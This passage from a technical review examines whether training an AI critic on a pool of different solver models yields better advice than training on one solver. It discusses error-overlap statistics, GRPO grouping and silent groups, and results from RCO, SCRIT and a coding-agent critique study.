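| Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon3 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3 7B and Falcon3 Mamba 7B | 0.06 | 0.11 |

After instruction tuning, Falcon3 was more similar to two other companies' models than to a Falcon model with a different architecture. The researchers suggest this is because developers use similar instruction data. Part of the rise in similarity may instead come from models becoming more confident. The similarity score uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so greater confidence can raise it even if the models' preferred answers stay the same.

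Base models may therefore add more variety, but not all of it is useful. Lu and colleagues found that Llama base models did badly partly because they were unfamiliar with the question-and-answer format. A critic could learn from them to correct formatting but learn little about reasoning. Such models would probably also revise poorly, since revising requires following instructions.

The same study compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, whose post-training includes reinforcement learning with GRPO. Post-training made the models better at solving problems and at checking answers from other model families, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. Qwen3 also checks its work as it goes, and 96% of its solutions contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Its remaining mistakes have probably passed at least one check, so a critic that only tells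 it to check again may add little.

Models can also acquire this habit without reinforcement learning, by training on another model's answers. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and 73% of their solutions contained such phrases, compared with 1–2% for the ordinary post-trained Qwen2.5 models. Solvers that share a base model can therefore answer very differently, and solvers trained on the same teacher's answers can pick up the same habits.

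None of these studies classifies the mistakes made by the base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of a single model. It is still unclear how much reinforcement learning itself changes the mistakes, beyond the effect of the supervised training that usually comes before it.

### Measuring the variety in a pool

Counting models overstates variety when the models share training data, a teacher or a base model. The 21 post-trained models in the verification study belong to four nominal families, but 17 are Qwen models or were built from one. The 12 solvers in *ProcessBench* come from only two developers. Models from different companies can also duplicate each other's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly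 stated connection between the two models.

It is safer to compare what the solvers do. One useful figure is the overlap of failed problems: the number that both solvers fail, divided by the number that at least one fails. Another is agreement on wrong answers, the share of jointly failed problems on which they give the same wrong answer. Suppose that solver A and three candidates to join it each fail 40 of the same 100 problems:

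| Candidate | Failed by both | Overlap of failed problems | Same wrong answer | New mistakes added to A's 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 60% | 24 of 30 (80%) | 16 |
| C | 20 | 33% | 6 of 20 (30%) | 34 |
| D | 30 | 60% | 6 of 30 (20%) | 34 |

B and D have the same overlap with A, but D adds more than twice as many new mistakes. C adds as many as D and also fails on 20 problems that A had solved, compared with 10 for D. Either figure alone gives an incomplete comparison. A second run of A is a useful baseline because resampling the same solver also produces some new mistakes, without adding another model.

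Overlap rises automatically when solvers fail often, so comparisons between solvers of different accuracy need a correction for chance. Error consistency, which Goel and colleagues took as their starting point, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here, agreement means that both solvers are right or both are wrong. Independent solvers with 60% accuracy would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of problems. A and B agree on 80%, so κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.58. κ is also 0.58 for D, but 0.17 for C. Goel and colleagues' score counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. If every question has ten options and each solver picks a single one, the score is 0.58 for B, 0.29 for D and 0.13 for C.

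Shared mistakes can also come from a faulty answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and some agreement of this kind came from flaws in the test. Someone assembling a pool should check these questions by hand, since a wrong key would penalise the critic for good advice.

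Types of error are harder to measure. Zheng and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, logic, concept and completeness, but they didn't ask their experts to label each mistake by type because they considered that intractable. A judge model can label mistakes more cheaply, as in the count of surface errors, but it may overlook the subtle ones that make a strong solver worth including.

These figures all describe the errors solvers make. To compare how two solvers revise, a researcher could give both the same wrong answers and critiques, then record which critiques lead each to a right answer. If the same critiques work for both, the second solver adds little to the pool as a reviser, even if its own mistakes are very different.

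## Training one critic on several solvers, step by step

Training with a pool adds a step to the loop described earlier, in which a solver is drawn for the critic to work with next. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains a tutoring model with a single fixed language model as the student, warns that the tutor may overfit to that student's mistakes and recommends a varied set of students for future work. Using a pool requires choices that don't arise with a single solver, such as how often to use each one and whether to tell the critic which one it is advising.

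### The pooled objective

Let w_s be the share of training that goes to solver s, with all the shares adding up to 1. One round of training then has five steps:

1. Draw a problem x, and draw solver s with probability w_s.
2. Solver s writes a first answer y.
3. The critic reads x and y and writes a critique c.
4. Solver s reads the critique and writes a refinement y′.
5. The critic earns R(y′) − R(y), the improvement in score.

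If g_s is the average improvement with solver s, the critic's training maximises

J = Σ_s w_s g_s,

the weighted average over the pool. A stricter alternative is to maximise the smallest g_s, so that the critic is as useful as possible to the solver it helps least.

Subtracting R(y) doesn't change which critic has the highest average reward, because the critic doesn't affect first answers. But it can change which solver counts as the worst case. If the reward were R(y′) alone, the worst case would nearly always be the weakest solver, even when the critic was already helping it a lot. With the subtraction, the worst case may be a strong solver that has few mistakes left to fix.

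The earlier example of local fixes and rewrites shows how the objectives differ. The table gives success rates with three kinds of critic when a weak and a strong solver have equal shares.

| Critic | Weak solver | Strong solver | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advises a local fix | 60% | 65% | 62.5% | 60% |
| Always advises a rewrite | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Knows the solver and adapts | 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

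A critic that can't tell the solvers apart should advise local fixes here under either objective. But once the strong solver's share passes 73%, rewrites give the higher average, even though the weak solver does worse with them. Optimising the average therefore suits a developer who knows how often customers use each solver and can set the shares to match. Optimising the worst case suits a developer who wants a minimum level of help for every solver in the pool, though it guarantees nothing for solvers outside the pool.

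Worst-case training can also be unstable. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, trained one language model on several kinds of reasoning task and kept raising the weight of whichever task had the lowest reward. Nearly all the weight went to that task and stayed there until another became the worst. To prevent this, they based the weights on recent improvement as well as reward, giving priority to tasks that were both weak and no longer improving. In a solver pool, a solver too weak to carry out any advice could take up most of the training without improving. Worst-case training has a longer history in games, but no study appears to have trained a critic this way.

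We can tell the critic which solver it is advising by adding s to its prompt. In principle this can't hurt within the pool, since the critic could learn to ignore the label. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that a critic could use the label. The researchers trained small models to write advice for a larger one, and in one task the larger model had to write reviews for five named users. Each user had a preference that the prompt did not state, so the advisor had to learn from rewards what each name implied. Across three personalisation tasks, the trained advisors reached 85–100% of the possible reward, compared with 40–60% for fixed prompts.

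A solver's name is useless to the critic if the solver is held out, however, because that name never appeared in training. A description that can be given for any solver, such as its success rate or a few of its past revisions, would be more likely to help with new solvers. No study appears to have compared critics with and without information about the solver.

Another variant separates the solver's two roles, making the error and revising the answer. Any model in the pool can fill either role, so four solvers give 16 possible pairs instead of four. A developer could then train the critic on a strong solver's subtle mistakes while checking that a weaker reviser can follow the advice. But a reviser much stronger than the model that made the error may solve the problem afresh and ignore the critique, while a much weaker one may not understand the answer it has to repair.

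No study appears to have trained a critic on refinements while varying the error source and the reviser separately, though existing work covers parts of this variant. Kim and colleagues gave one model's text and critique to a larger reviser, but only to compare untrained models. Gandhi and colleagues used two error sources, the coding agents CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, but no reviser affected their critic's training.

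### One first answer and one solver per group

GRPO reinforces a critique when its reward is above its group's average, so the effect depends on the other critiques in the group. Suppose a good critique raises a weak solver's success rate from 10% to 20% and a strong solver's from 70% to 80%, while a useless critique changes nothing. The critic writes one good critique and one useless critique for each solver. To ignore luck for now, let the reward be the solver's exact success rate.

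| Solver | Critique | Success rate | Advantage in one mixed group | Advantage in separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Useless | 10% | −1.15 | −1 |
| Weak | Good | 20% | −0.82 | +1 |
| Strong | Useless | 70% | +0.82 | −1 |
| Strong | Good | 80% | +1.15 | +1 |

In the mixed group, the useless critique for the strong solver scores higher than the good critique for the weak one, so training makes the useless critique more likely and the good one less likely. With a separate group for each solver, both good critiques get +1 and both useless ones get −1.

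Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, describe this problem for search agents, whose attempts at a question differ in how many searches they make. Before the division by the standard deviation, an attempt's advantage in a mixed group is the sum of two parts:

(reward − mean for attempts of its own kind) + (mean for its own kind − mean for the whole group).

The means are 15% for the weak solver, 75% for the strong one and 45% overall. The good critique for the weak solver is 5 points above that solver's mean, which is 30 points below the overall mean, so it gets 5 − 30 = −25 points. Only the 5 reflects the critique itself. The difference between the solvers accounts for 900/925, or about 97%, of the variance in the mixed group.

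This mostly adds noise. As long as the critic doesn't influence which solver it gets, the second part favours good and useless critiques equally often and averages out over many groups. In the table's mixed groups, good critiques have an average advantage of +0.16 and useless ones −0.16, so training still pushes in the right direction, but with a sixth of the force and much more random variation. The second part becomes a bias if the critique affects the choice of solver, for example if a system sends long critiques to the solver with the most room in its prompt.

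With a single right-or-wrong revision per critique, luck adds noise to the rewards even in separate groups. The average reward variance is 0.158 in separate groups and 0.248 in mixed ones, so mixing raises it by 57%. The useless critique for the strong solver gets a higher reward than the good one for the weak solver in 56% of direct comparisons and a lower reward in 6%.

Zhu and colleagues' method compares attempts mainly with others that made the same number of searches, and it improved on GRPO by up to 11.3 points on average across question-answering benchmarks. A critic may not gain as much from separate groups, because it doesn't choose its solver, whereas a search agent chooses how often to search. There is also evidence that mixed groups can work. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them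 to train several cooperating agents, accepting the extra variance in order to improve the system as a whole. In that work, all the agents share one underlying model and the groups become more uniform as it converges, whereas fixed solvers of different strengths would stay different.

The critiques in a group should share a first answer as well as a solver. Otherwise, a vague critique of an answer with a slip in its last line can get a higher reward than an excellent critique of an answer whose method can't work. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) makes the same point about agents: comparing actions taken after different amounts of progress confuses that progress with the value of the action. *Stronger-MAS* (2025), which trains teams of agents, requires every response in a group to come from an identical prompt, including the earlier exchanges between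 agents. A critic's prompt contains the first answer, so the same rule would require every critique in a group to address the same one.

R(y) is 0 for every wrong answer, whichever solver wrote it, so subtracting it doesn't repair a mixed group. Subtracting the solver's success rate at revising without a critique would work better. In the example, the four rewards would become 0, 10, 0 and 10, which would rank the critiques correctly even in the mixed group. But if good critiques raised one solver's success rate by 10 points and the other's by 2, some of the unfairness would remain. *WST* (2025), which trains a teacher to write instructions for a student model, uses a similar baseline. It subtracts the student's average score over ten attempts without instructions from the teacher's reward.

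Another solution is to give every critique to every solver and average the results. The good critique would then score (20 + 80) / 2 = 50 and the useless one 40, so they could be compared fairly in a single group. Each solver would have to revise once for every critique, and most would be revising another model's answer.

### Silent groups and sampling weights

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent if all its rewards are equal, so that it teaches the critic nothing. For a solver that succeeds with probability p after each critique, a group of G critiques is silent with probability

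p^G + (1 − p)^G.

Suppose that three solvers have success rates of 2%, 50% and 95%, and that these rates are the same on every problem. With groups of eight, equal sampling leads to a very unequal pool:

| Success rate | Silent groups | Share of the usable groups under equal sampling | Sampling share needed for equal usable groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 1% | 67% | 9% |
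| 95% | 66% | 23% | 28% |

The last column is the desired share divided by the fraction of groups that are not silent, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. In practice, that fraction cannot be calculated from a solver's average success rate alone, because a solver that always succeeds on half the problems and never on the rest also averages 50%, yet all its groups are silent.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the balance again. If k of the G refinements are right, the standard deviation is

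σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update is proportional to σ with division by σ and to σ² without it. In a group of eight, an even split therefore produces an update 1.5 times as large as a single success does with the division, and 2.3 times as large without it. So the division gives relatively more weight to solvers that nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. In large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p. Raising the weak solver from 10% to 20% then adds 22% more to the objective than raising the strong one from 70% to 80%.

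Solvers with middling success rates still have the most influence after the division. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the same imbalance between groups of users with different preferences, and proposes normalising each reward by the past mean and standard deviation for that group of users. A critic's trainer could keep these statistics for each solver. But no normalisation can extract a signal from a group of samples that all received the same reward, as *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) points out. In its experiment, different normalisation methods gave nearly the same result, while skipping prompts whose last group of samples had all received the same reward made a difference.

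Skipping silent groups shifts a pool's training towards the solvers that produce fewer of them. Ramesh and colleagues found the same problem when training on several tasks, and built a sampler that restores each task's intended share after silent groups are removed. Together with their adaptive weights, the sampler raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 points over GRPO, and by 6 points over a method that only discards silent groups and draws replacements. Their results suggest counting only usable groups when setting each solver's share, though they varied the tasks and not the models receiving advice.

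A trainer can also get a signal from some silent groups by making them larger. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) trains an agent with 16 attempts at tasks it has always failed, 8 at tasks with mixed results and 5 at tasks where it has always succeeded. Of 112 tasks that the agent had failed in all four trial attempts, 70 then produced at least one success and one failure. Bay and Yearick calculate that, to provide 95% of the signal of a very large group, a group needs 11 attempts when the success rate is 50% but 69 when it is 5%. A fixed group size therefore suits some solvers in a mixed pool much better than others.

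The choice of problems should also depend on the solver. Tang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem from their one solver and excluded the problem if all were right or all were wrong. In a pool, a problem that is too hard for a 3-billion-parameter solver may be ideal for a 70-billion-parameter one, so the filter should remove problem-solver pairs instead of whole problems.

A critic's reward depends partly on chance in the solver's revision, a complication that doesn't arise when a model trains on its own answers. A mixed group therefore doesn't prove that the critiques differ in value. If a solver ignores all advice and succeeds half the time, almost all its groups will be mixed, but the critic can't learn anything from it. A pilot run with ten revisions per critique could detect such solvers. A solver is worth sampling more often if one critique leads to eight successes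 and another to two, but not if every critique leads to about five.

### RCO: four solvers and one held out

RCO (Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization), by Yu and colleagues, is the most detailed example of pooled training with refinement rewards. Its pool has four solvers: the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion. All four answered 10,000 prompts covering dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code, and the researchers kept 2,000 initial answers from each. The critic's prompt did not name the solver.

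Yu and colleagues trained five critics, each from a different starting model. Each starting model wrote four critiques of every first answer, and each critique was used to produce five refinements, for a total of 160,000 refinements per critic. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each refinement with the first answer twice, with the order swapped to cancel any position bias. A critique's reward is the share of its refinements that the judge prefers to the first answer, which Yu and colleagues call critique utility.

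RCO doesn't use GRPO. Its objective rewards critique utility but penalises the critic for moving too far from its starting model. Write p(c) for the probability of a critique under the starting model, p_θ(c) for its probability under the critic in training, and U(c) for its utility. The best critic under this objective satisfies

log(p*(c) / p(c)) = U(c) / β − log Z,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z is the average of exp(U / β) over critiques of the same answer. The loss is half the squared difference between the two sides, with p_θ in place of p*, averaged over the four critiques. Each critique therefore has a numerical target for how much more or less likely it should become.

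Suppose four critiques have utilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the value Yu and colleagues used, log Z is 6.87. The target for the best critique is 8 − 6.87 = 1.13, so training should make it about 3.1 times as likely as it was at the start. Each middle critique should become 0.42 times as likely, and the worst 0.06 times.

Because Z is specific to each first answer, the loss avoids the unfair comparisons of a mixed group. A stronger solver might raise all four utilities by 0.2, but the targets would stay the same. If all four utilities were equal, every target would be zero and the loss would not push the critic away from its starting model on that answer. This is RCO's version of a silent group. Unlike GRPO, RCO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so answers whose critiques differ more in utility have larger targets.

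Yu and colleagues tested the critics with these four solvers and the held-out Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They drew 2,500 prompts from datasets they had not used before, and GPT-4 judged one refinement per critique. The table gives critique utility as a percentage, and the pool columns average the results for the four training solvers. In self-refinement, the solver revises its answer without a critique.

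| Critic's starting model | Held-out solver, untrained critic | Held-out solver, RCO critic | Pool, untrained critic | Pool, RCO critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 81.5 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 78.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 82.9 | 93.6 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4 | 89.1 | 75.0 | 83.1 |
| Auto-J-13B | 78.5 | 91.9 | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| UltraCM-13B | 71.4 | 90.3 | 61.6 | 75.9 |
| Self-refinement | 87.5 | 87.5 | 68.9 | 68.9 |

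All five trained critics helped the held-out solver more than self-refinement did, with scores of 89.1 to 93.6 against 87.5, while the untrained critics helped less, with scores of 71.4 to 82.9. Even the trained 7-billion-parameter critic helped Llama-3-70B more than its own untrained critiques, which scored 85.5.

The benefit carried over fully to the held-out solver, Llama-3-70B, by one of the two subtractions introduced earlier, but only partly by the other. Training the critic added 12.7 points on average for the held-out solver and 9.7 for the pool. Compared with self-refinement, the trained critics' advice added only 3.9 points for the held-out solver and 9.5 for the pool. The results differ because the untrained critics made Llama-3-70B's revisions worse than those it made alone, so much of its gain from training came from removing this harm. There was also less room for improvement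 above 87.5.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained the same five starting models on a judge's preferences between critiques, without using any refinements. This training also drew on answers from the pool, and it used five times as many prompts as RCO. The resulting critics scored 80.4 to 84.8 with the held-out solver, below self-refinement in every case. Training on the pool's answers was therefore not enough here to beat self-refinement. Rewarding critiques for what the solvers did with them seems to have made the difference, though it may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also use different loss functions.

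The held-out results all rely on a model as judge, though that model, GPT-4, was not the judge used in training. GPT-4 also rated the quality of the refinements from 1 to 10. Llama-3-70B averaged 6.78 with self-refinement and 6.88 to 7.21 with the trained critics, a small advantage on this scale. The researchers also found gains when they checked answers against answer keys and code tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 54.4% after self-refinement and 63.5% to 71.0% with the trained critics. But these figures combine all five solvers, so the held-out solver's share of the gain is unknown. The human evaluation covered only refinements by Llama-2-7B, a member of the pool.

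The test is also mild, because the held-out solver was a larger relative of Llama-3-8B and was no bigger than the largest model in the pool.

Most importantly for judging the value of a pool, Yu and colleagues did not train a critic on a single solver for comparison. A critic trained on 8,000 answers from Llama-3-8B alone might have helped Llama-3-70B just as much. Training with one solver can produce large gains for a larger related model. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor with only GPT-4.1 mini, which attempted a tax calculation, read the advice and revised its answer. The advice raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 76.8%. It helped GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, even more, raising its accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 tax cases.

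## Does a mixed pool produce a better critic?

RCO had no critic trained on a single solver to compare with its pool-trained critic, but a few other experiments compare one source with several. None is an ideal test, and describing the ideal makes it easier to see what each one lacks.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a researcher has four solvers, A, B, C and D, and can use up to 12,000 refinements to train each critic. They train one critic on 12,000 refinements from A, one on 12,000 from B, one on 12,000 from C, and a pooled critic on 4,000 from each. All four critics start from the same model, work on the same problems and then advise D, which none of them trained with. D might be an unusual solver, so the researcher repeats the test with A, B and C held out in turn. This takes eight critics, four trained with a single solver and four with a pool of three. Training each one three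 times, to measure how much the results vary by chance, takes 24 runs.

The critics have to train on the same total number of refinements, because more data usually helps. If the pooled critic had 12,000 refinements from each solver, it could do better just because it had more data. The problems have to be the same too, because a wider range of problems also helps. A simple way to do this is to give each problem to one randomly chosen member of the pool, so that every critic sees each problem equally often. The share of wrong answers should also be the same, since a weak solver's answers contain more mistakes to criticise. With GRPO, equal numbers of refinements still don't guarantee equal learning, because some solvers produce many more silent groups than others.

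The result also depends on which single-solver critic the pooled critic is compared with. Suppose that D's success rate is 36% with the critic trained on A, 38% with the one trained on B, 43% with the one trained on C, and 42% with the pooled critic. The pooled critic is 3 points better than the average single-solver critic and 1 point worse than the best. Pooling would be a good choice only for someone who can't tell in advance that C is the best training partner. Picking the best single-solver critic by its score with D slightly biases the comparison against the pooled critic, because the highest of three noisy scores is partly luck. The researcher should pick it using other problems or another solver.

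No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions for a critic that writes advice.

### Two coding agents in *Steer, Don't Solve*

Among studies of critics that advise separate solvers, the one by Gandhi and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. Their critics learn to copy Claude Opus 4.6's comments on the work of coding agents. The researchers collected these comments on 500 programming tasks, one for every five steps of an agent's work. In each comment, Claude checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or losing sight of the goal, and then gives a sentence or two of general guidance. The researchers told Claude not to include code or commands, because a small critic is unlikely to be good at both planning and implementation.

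The test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent resolves an issue if its changes to the code pass hidden tests. The researchers trained three 8-billion-parameter critics, one on comments about the agent CWM-32B, one on comments about a Qwen agent, and one on both sets. They also trained two 4-billion-parameter critics, one on the Qwen set and one on both. The table shows the percentage of issues that two agents resolved with each critic.

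| Critic | Training data | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Qwen3-32B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 20.0 | 8.8 | none |
| 4B | Qwen only | 24.6 | 10.8 | +3.3 |
| 4B | Qwen and CWM | 24.2 | 11.4 | +3.4 |
| 8B | CWM only | 23.6 | 11.4 | +3.1 |
| 8B | Qwen only | 26.2 | 10.6 | +4.0 |
| 8B | Qwen and CWM | 25.2 | 13.8 | +5.1 |

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that training on data from several agents gives larger overall gains. With the 8B critic, the mixture's average gain is 1.1 points higher than that of the better single source. With the 4B critic, the advantage is 0.1 points, or one more solved issue per 1,000 attempts.

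The paper is inconsistent about which solvers were held out. Its discussion of this comparison names Qwen3-8B as the agent behind the Qwen-only data, but its account of the training data, the notes to its main results and its appendix all name Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Qwen3-Next is more likely, since the 8B critic was built from Qwen3-8B, which could easily have been named by mistake. If so, Qwen3-Next was held out only from the critic trained on CWM data, and Qwen3-32B was the only agent held out from every critic.

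The scores fit this reading. At both critic sizes, Qwen3-Next did best with the critic trained on Qwen data alone, as expected if that critic was trained on Qwen3-Next's own mistakes. Qwen3-32B did best with the critic trained on the mixture. So the Qwen3-32B scores are the ones to use for judging how a pool affects a solver outside it, although Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the critic and one of the two training agents.

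The CWM set has 4,532 examples, and the mixture adds a comparable number from the Qwen agent. With three passes over the data in each case, the mixed critic trained on about twice as many examples and for about twice as many updates, so its lead over the CWM-only critic could come from the extra training. The amount of training can't be the only factor, because with Qwen3-Next the Qwen-only critics did better than the mixed ones despite training on about half as much data. But an example from the solver that the critic will later advise may be more useful than one from another solver. A CWM-only critic trained on 9,000 examples would have shown whether the second agent contributed anything beyond quantity.

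The mixed critics also helped four agents from other developers. The table shows the results for the 4B critic after both imitation and preference training.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Value of the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | +8.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | +6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | +18.0 |
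| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | +7.8 |

These are large gains for unrelated solvers, and training the critic increased them in every case. Some of the help was basic. Working alone, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution within its 150-step limit in only 36% of runs. The untrained critic raised this to 70%, and the trained critic raised it to 79%. After step 100, the critic's instructions include the number of steps left and a request to prioritise submission. That reminder can help an agent regardless of which agents supplied the training data.

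Gandhi and colleagues did not test single-source critics with these four agents, so the gains show that the critic's training transfers, but not that the mixed pool caused the transfer. Training with a single model can be enough for transfer to another developer's model. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor with only GPT-4o mini, and the advisor raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average reward from 0.433 to 0.836 on a task about writing reviews of the right length.

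### How much of the difference is chance?

The mixture's clearest win is with Qwen3-32B, which resolved 69 of the 500 issues with the mixed 8B critic and 57 with the CWM-only one. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of issues. With rates of 0.138 and 0.114 and 500 issues, this gives 0.021, or 2.1 points. The observed difference of 2.4 points is only 1.1 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to +6.5. Two equally good critics would differ by at least this much about one time in four. The lead over the Qwen-only critic is 3.2 points, or 1.5 standard errors, and equally good critics would differ by that much about one time in eight.

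The runs are not really independent, because both critics advised the same agent on the same issues. An easy issue is likely to be resolved with either critic and a hard one with neither, and such issues tell us nothing about which critic is better. A paired test uses only the issues that the agent resolved with one critic and not the other. If it resolved b issues only with the mixed critic and c only with the CWM-only critic, then

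SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

We know that b − c is 12, but Gandhi and colleagues don't give b and c for this comparison. If the runs were independent, they would disagree on about 110 issues. The real number is probably much lower, partly because all the runs with a given agent share their first five steps.

In their main results, they report that adding the trained 4B critic to Qwen3-32B produces a gain of 5.6 points, with a paired confidence interval of 2.8 to 8.4. The interval and p-value match 40 issues resolved only with the critic and 12 resolved only without it. These 52 issues are about half the 103 expected if outcomes with and without the critic were independent, which lowers the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.4.

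If the mixed and CWM-only critics also led to different results on 52 issues, the split would be 32 to 20. Equally good critics would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. The same 12-issue difference would pass the usual 5% threshold only if the two runs disagreed on 30 issues or fewer. So a paired test would somewhat strengthen the evidence for the mixture, but probably not make it strong.

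By the same formulas, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.4 points would require about 3,000 issues with independent runs, or about 1,400 with paired runs that disagree as often as in the example. SWE-bench Verified is too small for either, but a researcher could combine results from several held-out agents.

Pairing also doesn't account for random variation between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure. Two critics trained on the same examples in a different order would not resolve exactly the same issues, and a difference of 12 issues may not be much larger than that variation.

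### SCRIT: seven sources of mistakes

SCRIT (Self-evolving CRITic) offers a better-controlled comparison, but it varies only the source of the mistakes. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven solvers with different strengths answer a large set of mathematics problems. They then had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, write its own training examples. For each answer, the model studied another solver's correct solution. It then checked the answer step by step, stopping if it found an error, before giving a verdict and writing a corrected solution. Without a correct solution to study, it tended to approve wrong answers.

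The same model then checked each corrected solution, and the researchers discarded the critiques whose corrections it rejected. They then trained the model to produce the remaining critiques from only the problem and the answer.

They trained each critic on 10,000 examples and varied only the solvers whose answers it criticised. Correction accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the critic's corrected solution is right. The error identification score is an F1 score that combines the critic's accuracy on wrong answers, where it has to find the first faulty step, with its accuracy on right ones.

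| Source of the answers | Correction accuracy | Error identification |
|---|---|---|
| All seven solvers | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 56.5 | 39.8 |
| Mathstral-7B | 56.0 | 39.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 56.3 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 56.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 56.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 55.9 | 40.9 |

The mixture has the highest correction accuracy, but only by 0.3 points over the best single solver and 0.6 over the average. If the source of the answers made no difference, the mixture would still have a one-in-eight chance of ranking first of eight. In error identification it ranks fifth, level with the average single solver. Before this training, the model scored 53.0 on correction and 37.8 on error identification, so almost all of the improvement came from training on critiques, regardless of which solver supplied the answers.

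Other changes to the data mattered more. Drawing problems only from GSM8K and MATH, instead of from nine sources, lowered correction accuracy and error identification by 1.4 points each. Raising the share of right answers from a half to three quarters lowered correction accuracy by 1.7 points and error identification by 2.1. Error identification was 4.2 points higher when the critic trained on problems to which the solvers gave few different answers rather than many. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 170,000 examples raised correction accuracy by 1.5 points and error identification by 4.9, so in an experiment that gives the pool more data, the effect of volume could easily be mistaken for an effect of variety.

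One explanation is that 10,000 answers from a single solver, spread over problems from school to olympiad level, already contain most of the mistakes that a critic can learn from. This would fit the evidence from *ProcessBench* that some kinds of mistake depend more on the problem than on the solver. The filtering results in SCRIT also fit, since the share of critiques that passed the check varied only from 49% to 57% between solvers, but from 27% to 92% between problem sources.

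The single-solver sets still depended partly on the other solvers. Each solver wrote only one answer per problem, so the correct solution that the model studied before criticising an answer must have come from a different solver. The researchers also kept only problems that at least one of the seven solvers had solved and at least one had failed. Every critic in the table therefore learned from problems selected using all seven solvers' results, and from critiques informed by several solvers. This may have made the single-solver critics better than they would have been with only one solver available.

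The experiment also can't show whether a pool helps a held-out solver. The critic writes the correction itself, so no other model has to understand its advice, and the scores are not broken down by which model wrote the test answers. Training with the three Qwen solvers produced the three best scores in error identification. *ProcessBench*, which supplies four of the five datasets behind those scores, contains only answers by Qwen and Llama models, so familiarity with Qwen's mistakes may have helped. But the gap between the Qwen solvers and Mistral-Large is about half a point, which is too small to draw a conclusion from.

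### One problem and ten solvers

*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger advantage for mixing, but it uses critiques to teach a model to solve problems and measures problem solving rather than critique quality. In the main experiment, ten solvers each wrote ten solutions to a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Seven stronger models criticised each solution, and 600 critiques remained after filtering. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write these critiques and tested it on new problems.

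For comparison, they also took all 100 solutions from one solver. The table shows the trained model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and its accuracy on the three benchmarks that best show how uneven the differences were.

| Solvers | Average | MATH-500 | Minerva | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus only | 37.6 | 75.8 | 32.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct only | 38.7 | 74.4 | 30.5 | 64.7 |
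| Ten solvers | 42.2 | 76.4 | 40.4 | 63.4 |

The paper's text swaps the two single-solver averages, but the averages shown here match the individual benchmark scores. The ten-solver mixture is 3.5 points ahead of the better single solver. Nearly half of that lead comes from one benchmark, Minerva, and the mixture is slightly behind on AMC23.

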